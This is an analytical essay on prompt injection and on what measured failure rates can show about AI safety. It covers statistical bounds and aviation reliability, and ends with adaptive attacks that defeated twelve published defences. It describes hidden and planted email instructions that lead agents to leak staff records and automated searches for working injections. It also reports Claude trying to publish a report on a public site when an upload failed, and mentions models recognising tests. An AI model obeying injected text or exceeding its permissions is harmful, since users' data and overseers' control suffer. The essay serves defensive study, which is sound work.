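# Measured failure rates and guarantees: from prompt injection to AI alignment

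## Prompt injection, alignment and two kinds of safety claim

Prompt injection is an attack in which an AI system follows instructions contained in text it reads as data. The name dates from 2022, when developers had begun to build applications on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue the text they are given. Companies have since connected these models to mailboxes, browsers and databases. An agent is a model that uses such connections to work through a task in several steps, and agents have made prompt injection more dangerous. In a conference talk reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), security researcher Ariel Fogel pointed out that a successful injection once produced a bad answer and can now set off a chain of real actions.

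Security engineers disagree about what makes a defence against prompt injection good enough. Some train the model to resist attacks and measure how often it is still fooled. Others design the surrounding software so that even a fooled model cannot cause a given harm. People who make the broader safety claim that an AI system will not pursue aims its makers never intended face a similar choice.

### An assistant that reads email

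Suppose an office manager has an AI assistant that reads incoming email, looks up staff records and sends messages. Its language model only produces text, and ordinary software carries out these actions. The software assembles a prompt (the text the model receives) from the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request and the relevant emails. If the model's output is formatted as a request to use a tool, such as a staff database look-up, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again.

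The manager asks for a summary of unread mail. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction in white letters on a white background for any AI assistant to fetch the staff records and send them to an outside address for verification. The software copies this message into the prompt with the rest. If the model continues the text as though the instruction were part of its job, it outputs a request for the records and then a request to send them. Both requests are well formed and the assistant has permission for both, and the manager gets a summary without noticing anything wrong.

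In a demonstration from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asked a browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Such attacks don't need hidden text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like a dull follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It mentions in passing that the reader's assistant has full authorization to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. In testing, when the user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee, the attack worked half the time.

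Products in ordinary use have failed in the same way. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, in which a single email made Microsoft's Copilot leak files. The software developer Simon Willison described a case in January 2026 in which one email caused the mail assistant Superhuman to send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's online form. When OpenAI published *Understanding prompt injections* in November 2025, it had not yet seen attackers use the technique in significant numbers. Eleven months later, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails that target both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

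### Why SQL injection had a cure

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. SQL is the language software uses to query databases. A carelessly written website builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, such as one to find the customer with a given name. If a visitor types a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the quotation mark ends the name early and the database runs the rest as a command. For years, this let attackers read or alter whole databases through a box on a web page.

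Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection. The developer writes the command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. The database determines the command's structure without using the name, so whatever the visitor typed can only be a value to compare with other values. The defence handles hostile and harmless strings in the same way, without trying to recognize attacks.

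A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder. It receives its prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a likely next token from all the tokens so far. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that for the model there is no data and no instruction, "only ever 'next token'". The post, from December 2025, warns security professionals against assuming that the fix for SQL injection will also work for prompt injection.

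Developers do use tags to label parts of a prompt as the user's request or as web page content, and they train models to give the request priority. But the tags are also tokens, so their effect depends on what the model learned in training, whereas the database's software enforces the separation of command and value as a rule. The learned effect is weak. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the speaker mainly by the style of the text, and that they treat text written in a trusted speaker's style with the trust given to that speaker, whatever its label.

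Even with better tags, the assistant would still have to decide which requests in emails to act on. In a database query, the programmer knows in advance which part is the name. But the office manager may want the assistant to act on what an email contains, for example by sending the March invoice when a colleague asks for it. That email differs from the stranger's in the sender's authority and the manager's likely wishes, which are not matters of syntax.

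David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and recommends treating the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. On this view, a language model is inherently confusable, unlike ordinary confused deputies, which can be fixed, so designers should focus on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. If the remaining risk is too high, they should not use a language model for the job.

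### The argument over 99 per cent

Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, argued that no number of automated tests could rule out an attack with unforeseen wording, and that someone would eventually exploit a protection that worked in 99% of cases. He added that developers would have to start again with each new version of the model, because they couldn't know how it would respond to the old defences.

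The slogan version appears in Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, dated 26 September: "In application security, 99% is a failing grade." The post answers an article in *The Economist*, which had recommended the example of Victorian engineers. They could not trust the quality of their iron, so they overbuilt. Willison mostly agrees that software made from language models needs tolerances and redundancy of this sort, but not where security is concerned, because an attacker will go looking for the 1%. (Iron, one might add, does not study the bridge.)

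A defense that blocks 99% of malicious emails is weak even against an unsophisticated attacker. If each email has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who sends 300 has a 95% chance. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it against everyone else with the same assistant.

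Willison (2025), in a post of 16 June, rejects the usual reply that no security measure works every time and that it is therefore unreasonable to demand one here. He argues that parameterized queries protect completely against SQL injection, and that a developer who applies them wrongly can fix the mistake and restore complete protection. This is right, but the protection depends heavily on developers applying the queries correctly. According to David C, SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, before better defaults made them rare. Parameterized queries move the uncertainty from the attacker's ingenuity to the developer's care, which is a large gain because a colleague can check that care by reading the code.

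OpenAI's 22 December 2025 post on the Atlas browser says that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the attack makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". OpenAI's stated aim is to reduce real-world risk and make attacks steadily harder. To do this, it trained a model to write injections and test each one against a simulation of the agent, then retrained the agent on the attacks that succeeded. The argument for this approach is that a browser agent has to read untrusted text, which appears on practically every page and in every inbox, and has to be able to do most of what its user can do. It would be of little use if it lost either ability.

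The two positions have since moved closer together. In March 2026 OpenAI compared an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so a separate system caps the amount. The company now recommends designing agents so that even a successful attack does limited damage. In June it began to offer Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts outgoing network requests that could carry stolen data. Willison welcomed it but noted that its existence implies the default settings give weaker protection. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, replied in effect that most people would not want to lose the restricted functions, and that the mode suits users at higher risk.

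Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, also concedes that the laboratories' training appears to have made injection much harder, but still advises against deploying any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. Both sides measure failure rates and build limits, so they disagree mainly over whether a low measured failure rate can justify leaving an agent with a dangerous power.

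### What 10,000 clean tests would establish

Suppose the developer of the email assistant sends it 10,000 attack emails and it leaks no staff records. Four different claims might follow, and people easily confuse them.

1. *No failure was seen.* This is a report about the past, and it is only as good as the means of detection.
2. *The system passed the test.* This adds a standard, fixed beforehand, and a description of the attacks to which it applies.
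3. *The system will not fail in use.* This is a prediction about emails that nobody has written yet.
4. *The system cannot fail.* This rules the failure out, however long the system runs and whoever attacks it.

A public experiment illustrates the first claim. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited strangers to extract a secret file from an assistant by email. About 1,600 people sent 4,000 messages in three days. The total later reached 6,000 attempts, and the secret never leaked. However, around the five-hundredth email, the agent noted in its memory that it was probably the subject of a coordinated security exercise. It also began skipping messages after a few hundred attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. An office assistant that reads one bad email among a hundred routine ones is in a rather different situation.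 Most of the attempts were also single messages, and Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker with twenty exchanges would be more dangerous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more formal test of the second claim. In auto mode, a separate classifier reviews a coding agent's actions before they run. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, prepared 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in this mode. The attacks had been optimized against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result applies to attacks carried over from one model to others. Anthropic does not make the fourth claim. It says auto mode "does not eliminate risk" because it relies on classifiers, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

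Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, asked for more independent confirmation. Within three weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time. A reader pointed out to Willison that this was not strictly prompt injection, because the attack relied on the files around the model and the model never followed an instruction planted by the attacker. The distinction matters little to a user whose machine has been taken over, but it means the 720 clean attempts are still evidence about prompt injection and not about this kind of attack.

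The third claim has to be inferred from the second, and even under ideal conditions an assistant that passes every test may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is one attack in 100,000, and the test attacks are a fair sample of the real ones, it will get through 10,000 tests without a failure about 90% of the time. If the product then receives a million such attacks a day, it will leak records about ten times a day. Statisticians can use confidence bounds to state how high the true rate might be after a given number of tests without a failure, but the bound never reaches zero.

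No amount of testing can establish the fourth claim, which needs a different kind of argument. If the assistant has no ability to send anything, the stranger's email cannot make it send the staff records, however persuasive the wording, because the software contains no function that would carry out the request. This rules out only that specific failure, and the email may still fool the model into writing the manager a false summary. A product that must send messages needs a subtler design, such as Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, considers promising.

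Even then the impossibility depends on assumptions. For example, letting an assistant send email without approval only to its own user prevents leaks only if those emails can't pass data to anyone else. That assumption was false for Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. Willison reported in May 2026 that it could email the user's own inbox without approval and that those messages could contain images stored on outside servers. Opening a message fetched the images, which could send data to an attacker. Poireault records a similar warning from Fogel, who described agents whose own output changed the boundaries of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them.

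*Assurance* is justified confidence in a stated safety claim about a specified system and use, together with the evidence for it. *Statistical assurance* bases that confidence on how often the system failed in tests or in use. It reasons from the first two claims towards the third. *Guaranteed assurance* bases it on a proof or design argument that a stated failure cannot happen while stated assumptions hold. This is the fourth claim with its conditions written out.

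### Alignment

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals and respects the limits that its developers and users intend. OpenAI uses the word in connection with prompt injection when it describes training agents to ignore hostile instructions and stay "aligned with the user's intent". But a system can also depart from what people intend without an attacker. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices, where Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and a classifier blocked it. Nobody had planted an instruction to do this; Claude was trying to finish its task in a way its users would have forbidden.

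The email assistant could fail in the same way by sending the staff records to an outside service, either because the service would help it finish the manager's task or, in the case that most worries alignment researchers, because training had left it with some aim of its own. Removing its power to send would stop the records from leaving by that route in either case, just as it would stop the stranger. But it would not make the assistant's summaries honest or its advice sound, and much of what people hope for from an aligned system is of this kind. These qualities depend on trained behaviour, meaning what a model tends to do as a result of its training rather than what the surrounding software permits. The evidence about trained behaviour comes largely from tests. When developers can measure only failure rates, should the argument that a system is safe rest on those rates or on designs whose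 guarantees hold whatever the model does?

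## What a measured failure rate can show

Suppose nobody is attacking the email assistant. Its developer runs it on 10,000 ordinary inboxes and checks after each run whether it sent staff records to someone who should not have them. The developer wants to know how often customers will see that failure.

The simplest statistical model assumes that every run fails with the same probability $p$, whatever happens in the other runs. Statisticians call such runs independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). The chance that $n$ of them all succeed is $(1-p)^n$, and most of what testing can establish follows from this formula.

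### The rule of three

Suppose all 10,000 runs are clean. This does not show that $p$ is zero, but it counts against large values. If $p$ were 0.001, a developer would have to repeat the whole test about 22,000 times to expect one clean result. If $p$ were 0.0001, 37% of such tests would come out clean, so the result would be no surprise. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5% and reject any value of $p$ that would have produced a clean result less often than that. The largest value that survives is the 95% upper confidence bound, which solves

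$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so the bound is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three. After 10,000 clean runs, $p$ could still be as high as 0.0003. If customers start a million runs a day, the assistant could leak up to 300 times a day.

The 95% describes the method, not this particular assistant. A developer who applies the rule to many systems will set the bound too low at most one time in twenty. Greater confidence raises the bound only moderately, to about 4.6/$n$ at 99% and 6.9/$n$ at 99.9%. At any given confidence level, showing that the failure rate is below a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many clean runs.

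| Upper bound wanted on $p$ | Clean runs needed (95% confidence) | Time at one run a second | Failures allowed at a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 35 days | 1 a day |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 95 years | 1 in about three years |

A developer can cut the 95 years to five weeks by running a thousand copies of the assistant in parallel. But at one cent a run, the three billion runs would still cost 30 million dollars, and the result would not hold if even one run failed.

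### Tests with some failures

When a test does turn up failures, the standard calculation is one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Let $x$ be the number of failures in $n$ runs. The upper bound $p_U$ is the value of $p$ at which a count as low as $x$ becomes improbable, and the lower bound $p_L$ is the value at which a count as high as $x$ does. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the method to bound how often a language model gives a harmful answer. If every run fails with probability $p$, a fresh test of $n$ runs produces exactly $k$ failures with probability

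$$\Pr(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The two bounds satisfy

$$\Pr(X\ge x \mid p=p_L)=\alpha/2, \qquad \Pr(X\le x \mid p=p_U)=\alpha/2,$$

with $\alpha = 0.05$ for 95% confidence. Statisticians call the interval exact because it contains the true $p$ at least 95% of the time whatever $n$ and $p$ are, with no approximation.

If the assistant leaks records in three of the 10,000 runs, the observed rate is 0.0003 and the interval runs from about 0.00006 to 0.00088. At a million runs a day, that is about 60 to 880 leaks a day. With no failures, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is $1-(\alpha/2)^{1/n}$, or about 3.7/$n$. This is higher than 3/$n$ because a two-sided interval splits the 5% error probability equally between the two bounds.

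A developer who only wants to know how high the failure rate might be can assign the whole 5% chance of error to the upper bound. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this one-sided form to bound the share of malicious inputs that a guardrail (here, a model that screens inputs) misses. The method certifies the guardrail on examples that weren't used to generate its prompts. Otherwise, the guardrail might do well on those examples only because they had shaped it.

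The interval gives almost no warning of a rare failure until one appears in the sample. Nazeri and colleagues sampled many answers to one fixed prompt. At a low temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens less random, they saw no harmful answers and the lower bound stayed at zero. At a higher temperature they saw four, and the bounds jumped. Their own method uses the model's internal activations to search for harmful answers, so it gets a lower bound above zero much sooner.

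### From one run to many

The chance of at least one failure in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The calculation used for the attacker who sends 100 or 300 emails also applies to ordinary use. If $p$ is one in a million, an office that makes a thousand runs has a 0.1% chance of at least one failure, and the company that supplies all the offices has a 95% chance of at least one across three million runs.

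The formula also shows that clean test runs are weak evidence that a long period of use will be free of failures. After $n$ clean runs, the bound is the value of $p$ that satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. If the true failure rate equals that bound, the next $n$ runs have a 95% chance of at least one failure. To show with 95% confidence that a period of use has less than a 5% chance of any failure, a developer needs nearly sixty clean test runs for every use in the period. That is feasible for a spacecraft that will perform a manoeuvre once, but not for a product with a million runs a day.

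### What aircraft software taught

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power faced these numbers long before language models existed. The most quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend this figure as reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But they argue that nobody could show that complex software had met the requirement.

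In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated what it would take to demonstrate directly that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

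When a program fails, developers usually fix the fault and carry on. Reliability growth models are meant to predict from the record of fixes how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to an experimental program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. They calculated that, even if the trend continued, the program would have needed 23 fixes to meet the flight requirement, and testers would have waited about 340,000 years for the last of those bugs to cause a failure.

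Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Frequent faults appear early and developers remove them, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix may also introduce a new fault, so the failure-free hours before it are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. This applies quite strongly to a language model, because retraining it to remove one failure can alter its behaviour everywhere.

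Another hope was to build a reliable system out of unreliable parts. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered three separately written programs that vote on each output, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error. If the errors are independent, two programs fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is then about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Testers cannot settle which figure is right, because the joint failures they would need to observe are themselves ultra-rare. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to expect more joint failures than independence predicts. Some inputs are hard, and an input that defeats one program is more likely to defeat the next.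 Anyone who multiplies an AI agent's failure rate by the miss rate of the model that monitors it also assumes independence.

Butler and Finelli described one exception, a system that receives one input a day and that testers can test at a tenth of a second per input. They calculated that testers can reach the one-in-a-billion level for such a system in 1.3 years. They set the case aside because flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, but some uses of AI resemble it, such as a model that a company consults once a month on a single decision.

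Later work has not overturned the main conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the question after twenty years and pointed out that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests affordable. The doubt was now whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that judged each outcome was correct. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, which others had attributed to them, because what testers can show depends on the system and the budget. The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

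Regulators dealt with this in different ways. The avionics guidance of the time set no numerical targets for software errors and relied on good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini thought gave far less assurance than was needed. Under British nuclear guidance, engineers were never to assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. A plant designer who needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

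### What prior evidence can add

The calculations so far leave out anything the developer knew before testing. A Bayesian analysis includes this knowledge by expressing the developer's prior belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, then updating that distribution on the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini began with an observer who has no opinion and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. If this observer sees a system run for $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

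$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

So the chance of another failure-free period of the same length is 50:50, and a system needs a billion hours of testing without failure to have an even chance of running for another billion. Almost the same formula applies to runs instead of hours. After 10,000 runs without a leak, the observer should give the email assistant only a 1% chance of getting through its first day, a million runs, without one.

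Most developers have some opinion of a system's reliability before testing it, but if that opinion is strong, the conclusion depends mostly on it and little on the tests. In another of their examples, a system needs an even chance of lasting a million hours, and testers can give it only a thousand. One prior that leads to the desired conclusion already assigns a 46% probability to surviving the million hours, and the thousand hours of testing raise it to 50%.

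The belief would therefore have to come from somewhere else, most obviously from a good record with earlier products. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, an observer who started with no opinion puts the chance of another success at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes out of ten, the chance that the next product falls short is still one in twelve. This calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software. There is no obvious measure for successive language models either, whose makers change the data, the size and the training method between versions.

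A more useful prior belief is that a program has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that careful development and proof are direct evidence of this, but only indirect evidence of any particular failure rate. How much testing adds depends on the failure rate expected if the program is imperfect. Suppose an engineer gives even odds that a program is perfect and otherwise expects one failure in 1,000 runs. Then 10,000 runs without a failure raise the probability of perfection from 50% to above 99.99%. If the engineer instead expects an imperfect program to fail once in 100,000 runs, the same tests raise the probability only to 52.5%, because an imperfect program would probably have passed them too.

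An engineer might reasonably hold such a belief about a short piece of ordinary code, but it is much harder to hold about a language model, which samples its tokens at random from a probability distribution. Nazeri and colleagues observe that training can make the probability of a harmful answer extremely small, but rarely exactly zero.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A test that records only success or failure does not show how likely each query was to fail. Two queries may both have produced harmless answers, although one had a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing a harmful answer and the other had almost none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses this difference to predict failures that have not yet occurred. It calls the chance that a query produces a specified behaviour the query's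 *elicitation probability*.

The forecast concerns the upper tail of these probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions $-\log Q(n)$ falls as a power of $n$. The researchers convert each elicitation probability $q$ into a score, $-\log(-\log q)$. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, fit a straight line and extend it.

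Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. The natural logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −6.9 to −4.6. If it shrinks by a third with each further factor of ten, one query in 10,000 will reach 0.046 and one in 100,000 will reach 0.13. A developer who had seen no failures among the first 1,000 queries would learn that some customer's query will probably fail about one time in eight.

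Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

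A second experiment tested for misaligned choices when no one was trying to provoke them. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, varied, and the model answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on the questions that matter most, where no prompt in the sample had made the bad choice the more likely one. A multiple-choice answer may also be a poor guide to what the model would do as an agent.

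To find the chance of any failure in a whole deployment, the researchers replace the single $p$ of the cumulative formula with a separate probability $q_i$ for each query:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i).$$

This can be close to one even when no single query is dangerous, since many small probabilities add up.

In these experiments, the method extended the reach of a test up to a thousandfold, which direct counting cannot do, but the developer has to trust that the line stays straight beyond the data. Nazeri and colleagues fairly object that such forecasts are estimates with no proved bound on their error, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make. Their largest deployments were also small enough to check, so applying the method to billions of queries remains an extrapolation. In most of the misuse experiments, they measured the probability of one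 fixed harmful text, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key term. In 75% of cases there, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

### Certifying a defined set of prompts

Statistical certification still gives a proved bound and makes explicit what the bound applies to. The developer specifies a probability distribution over prompts, draws prompts from it at random, judges the answers and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure rate. The interval applies to the failure rate over all the prompts the distribution could produce, including the vast majority that nobody tried.

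*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applies this to conversations in which a user gradually works towards something like bomb-making instructions. A benchmark of 20 fixed conversations with five questions each can reveal at most 20 failures, but the same 100 questions can be recombined into ten billion sequences of five. The paper's system, C3LLM, places the questions in a graph and connects those with similar meanings. It then picks a sequence at random in one of three ways: choosing questions independently, following a path of related questions, or reacting to the model by moving closer to the harmful goal after an answer and further away after a refusal. A second model judges whether any reply gives away the harmful information.

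For the worst model, the certified lower bound reached 70%, meaning that, with high confidence, at least 70% of conversations drawn from that distribution produced a catastrophic reply. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier did best, and Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 did worst. Wang and colleagues take an interval of 40% to 60% to mean that at least 40% of the possible sequences can cause a catastrophe. This is true only if all sequences are equally likely. Otherwise the 40% is a share of probability, and a few common sequences may account for most of it.

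C3LLM handles one kind of risk, but the same group has built a more general tool called Lumos (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a programming language for describing prompt distributions. A Lumos program samples part of a graph, turns the sample into text or images, and passes the judged results to a statistical certifier. For driving scenes with a right turn in the rain, the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave a safe response at most 10% of the time. Another program certified with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 4B, a small language model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts. Lumos sampled these prompts, and a separate verifier bounded the probability of a leak over all the answers the model could give to each one.

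These headline results certify that failure rates are high. A few hundred samples are enough to establish that a model fails at least a quarter of the time, but certifying that it fails less than once in a million runs still takes three million runs without a failure. Chaudhary and colleagues nevertheless call black-box statistical certification the strongest guarantee attainable for real deployments, because any input space this large will contain some failures. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) agree that such methods give rigorous bounds but stress that these bounds hold only for specified input distributions. They look for stronger guarantees in the software around the model.

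### Tests drawn like the uses

Every number above assumes that the tests are drawn in the same way as the uses and that the judge is accurate. An imperfect judge is easier to correct for than mismatched tests. If the judge detects only 80% of leaks, whatever their kind, the rule-of-three bound rises from 3/$n$ to 3.75/$n$. But if it never detects a certain kind of leak, the tests provide no evidence about how often that kind occurs. False alarms also matter, because a judge that raises one per million clean runs would raise 3,000 in a test of three billion, and someone would have to check them all.

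Trials can be less independent than they appear, which makes the calculated bound on the failure rate too low. The 720 unsuccessful attempts against Claude Code's auto mode came from 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If all 720 were independent, they would put an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate of such attacks. But if repeats of a scenario nearly always have the same outcome, there are effectively only 72 independent attempts, and the bound is about 4%.

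The hardest condition to meet is that the test inputs resemble the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment. The same operating system was much more reliable at some sites than at others, and nobody knew how to use a figure measured at one site to calculate the figure for another. Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest building the evaluation from past usage or a small trial release, which works until customers find new uses for the product.

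A small mismatch between tested and real inputs can matter more than the size of the test. Suppose the developer never tested the kind of inbox that makes up 1% of real use, perhaps inboxes in another language. The 10,000 clean runs still bound the failure rate on the other 99% at 0.0003, but they place no limit on the rate in the untested 1%. In the worst case, every run on the untested inboxes fails, and the bound at a million runs a day rises from 300 leaks to about 10,300. Another million tests on familiar inboxes would still leave the bound at 10,000 or more. The mismatch may not be accidental, since attackers adapt their inputs to what the developer missed and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

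## Failure rates when an attacker adapts

Attackers choose the wording of their emails deliberately. If one wording in a billion makes the email assistant send out the staff records, random testing will almost certainly miss it and ordinary customers may never happen to write it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the assistant leaks records when it reads email $x$. A test on random emails estimates the average

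$$\bar q=\sum_x P(x)\,q(x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of test emails that are $x$. An attacker with unlimited time cares only about the worst case,

$$q_{\max}=\max_{x\in A} q(x),$$

where $A$ is the set of emails the attacker could write. The one-in-a-billion wording adds at most a billionth to the average but can bring the maximum to 1, so a low bound on the average says almost nothing about the maximum.

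Real attackers fall between the two because they have limited time but learn from their failures. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. It therefore depends on both the system and the attacker, including how many attempts the attacker makes and what the attacker knows.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks on twelve published defences by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

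The automated attacks ran in a loop in which a program proposed attack texts, scored how close each came to the goal, kept the best and wrote new versions of them. In one form, a language model wrote the variations and a second model graded them, for up to 800 tries per scenario. In another, the attacking model was retrained on its results. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences by hand, in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

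Eight of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks and encounters text planted to divert it. The table compares the benchmark's standard attack, which is the same for every defence, with the adaptive search. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for every defence except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | How it works | Stock attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds |
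|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off the trusted text | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a detector | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a detector | 28% | 90% |
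| PIGuard | Screens text with a detector | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

Nasr and colleagues measured both columns themselves. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same benchmark. Nasr and colleagues used different tests for the other four defences. Two of these, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. They also succeeded every time against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, and Data Sentinel, a detector whose developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

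The stock attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, a newer model, even with no defence, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Anyone who had tested a new defence on GPT-5 Mini with the stock attack would have measured an attack success rate of zero, even if the defence did nothing.

Knowing how the defence worked also helped the attacker. MELON assumes that an injected instruction will make the agent take the same action in both runs. Against an agent built on Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without details of how MELON worked. With those details, it produced injections that made the agent act differently in the two runs, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

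Success rates in the human contest varied widely depending on what one counts. Against one Gemini model defended by MELON, 0.4% of submissions worked. But across the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in 100% of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best single contestant managed 75%. For a company whose product faces thousands of attackers, the relevant figure is the 100%, not the average contestant's skill.

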